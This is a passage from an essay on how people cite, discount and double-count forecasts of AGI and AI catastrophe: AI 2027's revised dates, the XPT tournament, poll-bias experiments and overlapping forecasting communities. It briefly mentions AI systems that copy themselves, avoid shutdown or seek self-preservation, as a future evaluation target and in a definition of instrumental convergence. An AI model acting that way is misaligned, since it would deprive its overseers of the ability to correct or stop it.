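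Marcus had earlier dismissed the scenario as fiction, not science. He could still fairly report that Kokotajlo, its best-known author, had become less confident, since people rarely revise their views in their critics' favour without a reason. But if Kokotajlo's change of mind counts as evidence when he moves the date later, it also counts when he moves it earlier.

Newspapers made the change look larger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with a new median or a new model's output. According to the AI Futures Project, several also mistook the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, although the site was using Lifland's settings.

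The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared the scenario's date of 2027 with a forecast of the early 2030s for AI that can code autonomously, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. A reader would think that the forecast had slipped by about seven years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years and Lifland's by three to four. The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

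Over a longer period, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had moved much further in the other direction, towards earlier years. Kokotajlo's estimates imply a median of roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and by November 2020 he gave 2030. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. A sceptic who quotes only the change in 2025 and an advocate who quotes only the move to earlier dates since 2018 are each describing part of the same record.

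#### When the dates moved earlier again

The change Marcus had announced lasted only a few months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

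Two months after that, Voss (2026) still presented the January story as current in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, writing that Kokotajlo had changed his median from 2027 to 2034. His median before the change was 2028 or later, his January median was December 2030, and he had since published two updates towards earlier dates. Voss's article appeared on a minor news site and is weak evidence about critics in general, but it shows that a misreported forecast can still be repeated after it has been corrected and replaced.

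People could also choose which of the scenario's graded predictions to cite. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. A sceptical article on the blog Second Thoughts stressed that the speed-up AI gives to human work had reached only 17% of the predicted level, but also reported that AI companies' revenue was at 80%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since exceeded the prediction. The speed-up and revenue figures were both relevant, but neither is enough to determine whether AI research will soon be fully automated.

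On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues returned to forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

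Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the current speed-up due to AI. Even the forecast in their model that most favoured fast progress had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. However, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, pointed out that the estimated speed was 1.9 times, that alternative assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR had described the 80% as a guess. The report also kept the condition that nobody deliberately slows down.

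The AI Futures Project was less careful in its own headline, where it wrote that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All", with "Looks Like" as the only qualifier. Ten months earlier, the group had complained that newspapers made it sound confident about 2027. The text below the headline gives probabilities and conditions. The original scenario's supporting material did too, yet many readers remembered only the year.

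People who disagreed with the new date quoted it mostly to argue with the reasons behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the update went in the right direction, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now objected that they concern only the automation of AI research. A lack of data in other fields might still hold back an AI that excels at research, and METR had no evidence on whether it would.

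Marcus hasn't changed his forecast. In early December 2026 he told a technology summit in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. He argued that current systems are unreliable and lack deep understanding. Those arguments never depended on Kokotajlo's dates, so the change in those dates doesn't weaken them. But in 2025 Marcus also cited Kokotajlo's agreement as support, which he can no longer do.

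## What experiments show about accepting unwelcome forecasts

A single case such as Marcus's can't show whether a person rejects a forecast out of dislike or for a good reason. To study the question, researchers have had people who disagree about AI argue for months and recorded whether anyone changed their mind. They have also randomly assigned people to see different poll results and asked how much they trust the poll. Randomized experiments of that sort using AI forecasts are hard to find.

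### Four months of argument

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Participants first forecast individually. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw what the other groups had written and could revise once more. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to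 weigh the benefits of science against its dangers, people typically spent dozens of hours taking part.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do that for 2100, so they also paid people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast, with bonuses for those who did this well and wrote persuasive arguments. This gave participants good reasons to argue well and to learn what the others thought, but for 2100 nobody earned anything directly by accepting a good argument.

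The superforecasters finished the tournament with a 0.38% forecast of extinction from AI, and the AI experts finished with 3%. If each group had given the other's forecast as much weight as its own, they would have met at 1% or 2%. Morris, who wrote up the tournament's lessons with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that the team had expected forecasts to converge, but participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

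Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were forgotten, and never getting to know a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the planned arguments between the groups may have been one-sided. If people hardly engaged with the other side, the fact that they didn't change their forecasts is only weak evidence that they were discounting unwelcome ones.

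The tournament's organisers suspected that the clumsy format was not the only problem. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the outcome will come too late to show they were wrong.

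The extreme long-range forecasts also have an innocent explanation, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable than people would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and an alarming one for 2100. The proponents' overestimate of how widely their colleagues shared their worry is harder to explain away, since participants could see one another's arguments and had money at stake, but it doesn't show that the proponents were wrong about AI. Such overestimates may still affect which forecasts people cite, because someone who thinks their worry is more widely shared than it is will be likely to mistake a normal low forecast for an outlier and leave it out.

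The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This result may be partly automatic, which would weaken it as evidence for the sceptics. Most people assume that others think somewhat as they do, and in a tournament where most forecasts are low, that assumption is most accurate for people whose own forecasts are low.

### Recruiting people who disagree

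In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had 11 experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

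For eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than a trillion dollars a year.

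The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which narrowed the gap in percentage points by a fifth. But small probabilities are easier to compare in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where going from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large a change as going from 10% to 18%. On that scale, the sceptics' median moved about 3% of the way towards the other group's starting point, and the concerned group's moved about 5%.

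Even this may exaggerate how much the participants persuaded each other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap mostly reflects how they were selected. The concerned group's final median (20%) was about 170 times the sceptics' (0.12%), whereas the AI experts' median in the XPT was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two studies asked about slightly different catastrophes, but that can't explain much of the difference. Anyone who quotes the 0.12% and 20% figures as the views of superforecasters and experts in general is therefore misusing the study.

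Recruitment also affects how to interpret the lack of movement. People with extreme views are probably harder to persuade than most. But a forecast that is extreme partly by chance tends to be less extreme when the same person answers again, so a little convergence would be likely even without discussion.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the report, one superforecaster argued that if a long argument fails to move "smart people with no particular reason to be biased", it probably isn't a good one. Another commenter replied that the organisers had picked these superforecasters for their scepticism. One of the two experts in the sceptical group thought the superforecasters' stubbornness was still informative, because they could have found holes in their reasoning and raised their forecasts by a few points. The superforecaster pointed out that nobody had chosen the XPT superforecasters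 for scepticism, and they hadn't moved either. That is a fair answer, but it only concerns how persuasive the arguments are to superforecasters, and the same studies show that the sceptics' arguments didn't persuade the experts.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well, although a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. In the wider debate, people may know much less about each other's arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek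 things like self-preservation. An expert who dismisses a 20% forecast without knowing that argument is uninformed, but not necessarily biased.

The two groups also agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both thought AI would very probably be better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed mostly over timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone could therefore cite the same 11 sceptics for a risk of 0.12%, using their headline forecast, or 30%, using their thousand-year forecast.

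People who haven't taken a side can change their views a lot in one evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, found that the median estimate of existential risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. But this audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, so the talk may have told many of them something they were ready to believe.

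People also fail to agree on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had worked with their academic opponents, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave more complicated answers. These scholars could usually look at the results of a joint experiment, whereas people arguing about 2100 have only each other's reasoning.

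### Polls that favour one's own side

None of these studies randomly varied the forecast that people saw, so they can't separate dislike of the number from doubts about the people behind it. Experiments on opinion polls can make this distinction, and *All the Best Polls Agree with Me* (Madson and Hillygus, 2019) reports two of them.

In April 2017, researchers showed 600 Americans recruited online a poll on whether immigrants from Muslim countries should have to register with the government. The researchers had invented the results and attributed them to Gallup. Each participant saw, at random, a majority of 61% to 34% in favour, the same majority against, or a near tie. The description of the poll's methods was the same in every version. Participants then rated the poll's accuracy, trustworthiness and informativeness from one to five, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

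People who saw a majority for their own side rated the poll two to three points higher on the 13-point scale (roughly 0.6 to 0.9 of a point on the original five-point scale) than people who saw a majority against them. Among people who saw a near tie, the two sides' ratings didn't differ significantly.

The second experiment, in October 2016, involved 1,448 people from a national survey. Some saw a poll with Hillary Clinton leading Donald Trump by 51% to 42%, and others saw one with her leading by 47% to 46%. When the lead was large, her supporters rated the poll about three points higher than his did. When it was small, their ratings again didn't differ significantly, so her supporters probably didn't just trust polls more in general. Madson and Hillygus didn't include a large Trump lead because respondents would have found it hard to believe at the time.

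In the same experiment, supporters of both candidates became about half a point more enthusiastic about their own candidate, on a nine-point scale, after seeing Clinton's large lead. Other researchers have failed to find such hardening. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups' median forecasts instead moved slightly towards their opponents'.

Kuru, Pasek and Traugott, in *When polls disagree*, found the same preference for favourable polls in a nationally representative sample, using two polls before the 2016 election. The bias was weaker when the polls clearly differed in quality. More educated people were better at identifying the good poll, and less educated people became less biased. Traugott was gloomier in the University of Michigan's *Voters agree with polls that favor their candidates*, saying that people judge polls by whether the results confirm their beliefs and not by the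 methods. But the experiment suggests that methods make some difference when people can compare them.

These experiments show that an unwelcome result lowers people's trust in a poll, but this isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose a Clinton supporter thinks there is an 80% chance that she has a large lead, and a Trump supporter thinks there is a 20% chance. Both believe that 70% of polls are sound and always right, and that the others are no better than a coin toss. Then a poll shows a large Clinton lead. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the poll is sound becomes

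- 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 79% for the Clinton supporter
- 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 48% for the Trump supporter

Both have reasoned correctly, yet they now disagree about the poll. Madson and Hillygus argue that their design separates biased reasoning from this kind of updating, because people with the same prior opinion reached different conclusions depending on the result they saw. But that also happens in the example, so their argument isn't convincing. An honest reasoner can't rate the poll lower and also leave their estimate unchanged. The Trump supporter's estimate of the chance of a large Clinton lead should rise from 20% to 59%.

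The preference for agreeable numbers probably extends to AI forecasts, which also summarise many people's opinions by methods that most readers don't know. It may be stronger for AI forecasts, because a forecast for 2100, unlike an election poll, can't be checked soon. Readers will also find it harder to identify the better AI forecast, because specialists disagree about whether superforecasters or AI experts deserve more trust.

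The size of the effect can't be applied to debates about AI, because nobody can convert three points of credibility into a change in someone's estimate of extinction risk. The participants were also ordinary Americans judging polls on matters of party loyalty. They only had to rate the polls, whereas a professional writer decides what to mention and can still include a forecast they distrust.

### Which XPT group forecast AI better

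If one side had a better forecasting record, it would have a good reason to ignore the other. By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
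|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four outcomes came from the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so the combined evidence favours the experts by closer to a single ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

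Despite their advantage on AI, the experts were only about as accurate as the superforecasters across all 38 questions in the tournament. The experts had also expected faster progress in green technology, where they were less accurate. For example, they forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Part of the experts' success on AI may therefore come from expecting technology in general to advance quickly.

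The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of long-term risk. Neither group can therefore use these scores to dismiss the other's forecast, which was 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes the one about Bostrom affirming that AGI exists, to which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

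### When staying put is reasonable

It can be reasonable not to move towards a crowd's forecast, because people start from different assumptions and can't be sure that others are reporting honestly. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann is sometimes taken to mean that rational people can't go on disagreeing. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, the theorem applies to people who start from identical prior probabilities, know each other's current estimates and know that they are all rational.

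The adversarial collaboration seems to fit this description. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. Eight weeks of discussion may not change which starting point someone finds more natural.

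A person may also simply know more than the crowd. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model has a good reason to give less weight to forecasters who haven't. How much less depends on how large each side's errors tend to be. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best weight to put on the crowd is

w = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the person's own errors and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the crowd's. If the engineer's errors are typically half as large as the crowd's, the crowd's forecast should get a weight of 20%. An engineer who expects AGI in 2030 and sees a crowd forecast of 2050 should then move to 2034. Ignoring the crowd makes sense only if its members know nothing the engineer doesn't, or if the engineer has already taken their opinion into account.

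The same formula makes the participants in the adversarial collaboration look less reasonable. Moves of 3% and 5% would make sense if each group thought its own errors were about a fifth as large as the other's. Either group could be right about that, but not both. However, some participants knew before they started that others disagreed and may have already adjusted their forecasts, in which case hearing the same disagreement again gave them no reason to move further.

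One way to tell reasonable confidence from motivated dismissal is to ask people in advance what would change their minds. To be consistent, a person's current estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. The institute gives the example of a concerned person whose estimate is 25% and who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. That person could expect to drop to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

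In the adversarial collaboration, the question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said they would become more worried if it did, and the concerned group less worried if it didn't. But on average, the answer should reduce the gap between the sceptic and the concerned participant in the median pair only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The two groups will probably still disagree in 2030 even if everyone is honest, so a better test of honesty is whether people change their minds as they said they would.

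Another check is whether people reason the same way about other subjects. The concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, and a commenter asked whether they do so on most questions or only on AI. The commenter suggested that doing so only on AI might be special pleading. The XPT superforecasters pass a rough version of this test. They expected slower progress than the experts did in both AI and green technology, so their caution about AI looks like a general habit, even though it hurt their accuracy on the AI benchmarks.

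Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute thought this was probably because people trust their peers to notice important evidence, though it could also be because they want to fit in.

A randomized experiment could test for motivated dismissal more directly. Researchers could describe the same panel of forecasters to all participants, then tell half that the panel puts extinction from AI at 1% and the other half that it says 20%. They would record how credible participants find the panel and how far their own estimates move. Honest sceptics would trust the panel less after seeing 20%, but they would still move a little towards it. Better evidence could not easily explain why sceptics trusted the panel at 1% but ignored it completely at 20%, because both groups would have the same evidence.

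## When a community's forecasts are cited as outside confirmation

People who warn about AI often cite forecasters who expect AGI soon or see a real risk of catastrophe. Some critics answer that the forecasters and the people giving the warnings belong to much the same community, so the forecasts add little to the warnings. If the critics are right, citing the forecasts as independent support is circular, because the forecasters already held the view or took it from the same sources.

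In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think people who already fear AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. This would raise the community's average estimate of extinction risk even if no individual forecaster were biased. They also doubt that combining many forecasts helps, since most forecasters may share the same biases.

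A community's forecast may not be independent of the advocates who cite it. The same people may both forecast and advocate, or forecasters and advocates may be different people who rely on the same few reports. An advocate's claim may also move a forecast that advocates later cite. Counting the people who belong to both groups isn't enough to show whether a forecast is independent, because a forecaster who has never met an AI risk advocate may still have taken a probability from an advocate's report.

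### How much a second opinion adds

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Two reports then support it, each three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The first report triples the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. If the second report is independent, it triples them again to 1 to 1, or 50%. If it only repeats the first, the reader should stay at 25%.

Even a moderate chance of copying removes most of the second report's value. Suppose an author working alone would endorse the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false, but the second author has a 50% chance of copying the first. If the first author endorses the claim, the second will too 80% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false. The second endorsement then multiplies the odds by only 1.33, instead of the 3 it would contribute if it were independent. A reader who started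 at 10% would end at 31% after both endorsements.

For a crowd of n forecasters, the number of independent forecasters that would be equally informative is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides the variance by n, but averaging correlated errors divides it only by the smaller number given by the formula. With r at 0.3, a crowd of 1,800 is equivalent to about 3.3 independent forecasters. A crowd of ten is equivalent to 2.7, so the other 1,790 people add very little. Metaculus publishes a weighted median rather than a plain average, so these figures are only a rough guide to its forecasts.

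Nobody can measure r for forecasts of AGI until AGI arrives. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of forecasting by AI models, gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds on other questions. At 0.1, the crowd of 1,800 would be equivalent to about ten independent forecasters.

Adding a different kind of crowd helps much more than adding people to the same one. Suppose the errors within each of two large crowds have a correlation of 0.3, but errors in one crowd have a correlation of only 0.1 with errors in the other. Averaging the two crowds' forecasts is then as good as averaging those of five independent forecasters. If the correlation between the crowds is also 0.3, the second crowd adds almost nothing, however many people are in it.

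A group's forecast is no evidence about a claim if the group would have given the same forecast whether or not the claim were true. If a group would put the risk of catastrophe at 25% whether AI is dangerous or safe, a reader who started at 10% should stay there after hearing the forecast. If the group has a 90% chance of giving a figure that high if AI is dangerous and an 80% chance if it is safe, the reader should move only to 11%.

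Friendships between forecasters and advocates matter less than whether the forecasters respond to evidence. The Metaculus date for general AI moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. That crowd was clearly responding to something, even if part of the change came from new people joining it. Estimates of extinction risk barely moved during the XPT's months of argument, and probably only a catastrophe would prove a low estimate wrong. Circularity is therefore a more serious worry for forecasts of risk than of dates.

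### The same people on both sides

The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He started them at the same time and meant Metaculus partly to serve the institute, by estimating what might happen and identifying people who are good at predicting it. The institute published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI training projects. In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Aguirre said the institute still wanted a pause in AGI development.

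Aguirre told Filan that Metaculus had been "surprisingly little" use to the institute, because a change from 70% to 80% hardly ever affects a decision. He had found it more valuable to turn a vague concern into a question that people could settle. He also said the crowd's numbers usually didn't surprise him. That could be because the crowd thinks like its founder, or because the crowd is accurate and he is well informed.

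Aguirre said that whether the Metaculus date for AGI is 2030 or 2035 makes "quite a big difference" to what people in AI safety think about, because the site has a track record and gathers the wisdom of "the right sort of people". That is a sensible reason for an AI safety researcher to look at the forecast when choosing what to work on, but a weaker reason to show it to a sceptic, who may suspect that the right sort of people are those who already take AGI seriously.

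On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone speaking partly for the institute defended a Metaculus forecast by citing "heavy overlap" between Metaculus and effective altruism, and said that most of the top forecasters knew the arguments. The commenter meant this as praise for the crowd's knowledge, but the overlap also supports critics who doubt that such forecasts count as outside confirmation.

The institute once cited a Metaculus forecast to defend the rules of its own contest, in which people imagined a good future with AGI. The rules assumed that AGI would have existed for five years without a catastrophe or a singularity (change too rapid to foresee). When readers called this implausible, one of the people responsible replied that Metaculus put the chance of such a slow transition at about 20%. This is close to circular confirmation, since the institute cited a crowd that its own co-founder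 had gathered. But the forecast was cited in support of a less alarming future than many AI risk advocates expect, and only to show that the scenario was possible.

Aguirre's role gives him little control over the community's forecast. By December 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of general AI, and his own forecast would count no more than another made at the same time. He had more chance to influence the wording. A user called Anthony, presumably Aguirre, wrote the weak AGI question, whose narrow tests produce the early dates that campaigners like to quote. But he wrote it in 2020, about three years before the pause letter, and the tests are public. There's no sign that he chose them to produce an early date.

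#### Samotsvety and AI 2027

Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* and belongs to Samotsvety, whose forecasts people often cite alongside that scenario. When Astral Codex Ten introduced *AI 2027*, it presented Lifland as the top-ranked forecaster in an initiative run by the research organisation RAND, and directed readers to "his forecasting team". That is a fair way to describe an author's qualifications, but anyone who cites Samotsvety as outside support for *AI 2027* is partly counting Lifland's judgement twice.

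Lifland's own forecast probably explains little of the group's. Eight members of Samotsvety forecast AGI in early 2023, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined their forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds. If one member's odds had been a tenth as high, the group's chance of AGI by 2030 would have been about 23% instead of 28%. It matters more how much Lifland and the other seven have learned from each other over years of forecasting together, but nobody outside the group can easily tell.

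Eli Lifland also co-founded Sage, which builds forecasting tools and works on AI Digest, according to his profile from MATS, a research training programme. AI Digest's posts helped recruit the 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025, a group that leaned towards early dates. Someone could therefore cite *AI 2027*, Samotsvety and the AI Digest forecasters as three sources with early dates, though Lifland was involved in all three. Each source still includes work by many people who were not involved in the other two.

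#### Who answers the questions

Surveys of the people who answer the AI questions on Metaculus are hard to find, but the XPT surveyed its participants. 44% of its experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of its superforecasters. The experts were also much more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup.

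Some of this overlap was unavoidable. The organisers wanted experts on threats to humanity, and people who think such threats are unlikely seldom make a career of studying them. The organisers also advertised on blogs and Twitter, where interested people were more likely to see the invitation. The XPT experts' 3% therefore shouldn't be treated as the view of AI researchers in general. It better reflects what people think after choosing to study these risks and then arguing about them for several months.

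### The same reports

In October 2022, 91 users of two forums popular with people in AI safety answered a survey about whose opinions they relied on to predict when AGI would arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that they most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose long report estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need. The post's author suspected that there was more deference than the survey showed, because some of the people named less often probably relied on those named more often.

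Anyone could take the survey, and people proud of having their own view may have been more likely to respond. It also covered only forum users rather than forecasters in general. Still, if ten people give similar dates and six of them got theirs from Cotra, a reader has heard at most five independent opinions. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a companion post, suggests telling listeners when a date comes from someone else.

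Some forecasters warn readers that their forecasts aren't independent of earlier ones. One contributor to *forecasting thread existential risk*, which invited people to post their own probabilities, said they had drawn on an earlier thread and on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates. The contributor warned that readers who had already changed their minds because of those sources would be "double-counting some views and evidence" if they treated the new forecast as independent.

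#### How Epoch AI combined five sources

In early 2023, Epoch AI reviewed the best-known forecasts of transformative AI or AGI. Eight of its staff rated how much they trusted each source, and Epoch used the average ratings as weights to combine the judgement-based forecasts.

| Source | Weight | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 2040 |
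| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 0.08 | 2059 |
| Combined | 1.00 | 2045 |

The first four sources, which received 92% of the weight, are linked to one another. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus. Cotra's forecast came from an updated version of the model in the earlier report, and Karnofsky, then one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, drew on several of the models that Epoch AI was reviewing. The staff gave the least weight to the survey of 738 AI researchers. They had some reason to be wary, because only 17% of those invited had replied.

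Epoch AI cautioned that the sources defined AGI differently, but it didn't describe any correction for overlap. A commenter on the forum version of the review, *literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, wished it were easier to tell how independent the sources were and assumed that the Metaculus forecast already took the others into account.

The five sources in the table are weighted unequally, so even if they were independent, they would be worth only about 3.8 equally weighted ones. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess, they would be worth only about 1.6 independent, equally weighted sources.

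Correcting for overlap has less effect on the combined forecast. If we treat Metaculus and Samotsvety as one source and give the four remaining sources equal weight, the combined chance of AGI by 2030 falls from about a quarter to 19%. A reader who made this correction would have nearly the same best guess as Epoch AI, but should be much less confident in it. When several related sources agree on a number, people are more likely to overestimate its reliability than to choose the wrong number.

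#### Shared sources can also make people too cautious

Relying on the same report can produce late dates as well as early ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, on whom so many people had relied, described forecasts from that January as already "much too conservative". Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. By early March the best measured model had already reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Everyone who copied Cotra's forecast in January would have expected slower progress than occurred.

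Some of the figures that sceptics might quote also depend on Cotra's work. The XPT had no direct question for superforecasters about when the computing power for transformative AI would become affordable. Hadshar put some of their answers to other questions into Cotra's model and got a chance of about 3% by 2030, compared with the 8% Cotra gave in 2020. The gap reflects a real disagreement about the inputs, but a flaw in the model would make both figures wrong.

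### Forecasts that influence later forecasts

Before giving their own estimates of AI risk, XPT participants could read a list of seven earlier ones. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that most came from sources close to effective altruism, and suspected that the experts, whose final median was 3%, had stayed near a number on the list because they saw it first.

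The superforecasters could read the same list and finished at 0.38%, so the list can't have determined the answer by itself. Another commenter thought the experts resembled the people behind the earlier estimates and would have given similar numbers anyway. Both explanations fit the results. To tell them apart, the organisers would have had to give the list to a random subset of the participants.

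Anchoring may have lowered some estimates. A participant who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% guessed that others had taken Ord's 10% as the most alarmed position and didn't want to seem more extreme. Another participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had used the method of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. Those forecasters used their own probabilities, but their forecasts would still omit anything missing from his list of steps.

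The XPT medians are now well known and could anchor later forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a future tournament also pays people for predicting one another's answers, a participant could do well by staying close to the published medians, since everyone else knows them too. If participants did this, a second tournament would appear to confirm the first. This applies equally to the sceptics' median of 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

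A forecast can also move because somebody makes an argument. In 2020, one of Metaculus's most active users reported that a single comment of theirs had "arguably" changed the crowd's estimates of existential risk by about 10%, and added that the comment hadn't been very insightful. The user didn't say whether the estimates rose or fell, or whether the change was 10 percentage points or a tenth of the earlier estimate. Forecasters should change their minds when they hear a good argument. The reasoning becomes circular only if people who accept the argument then cite the new forecast as separate evidence for it. This user was instead giving reasons to distrust the forecasts.

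Some questions depend on advocates' opinions. The XPT's question about Nick Bostrom is an example, since his book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI. The question is easy to settle, but the answer depends on what Bostrom says, so it would be a mistake to use it to support his views on AGI.

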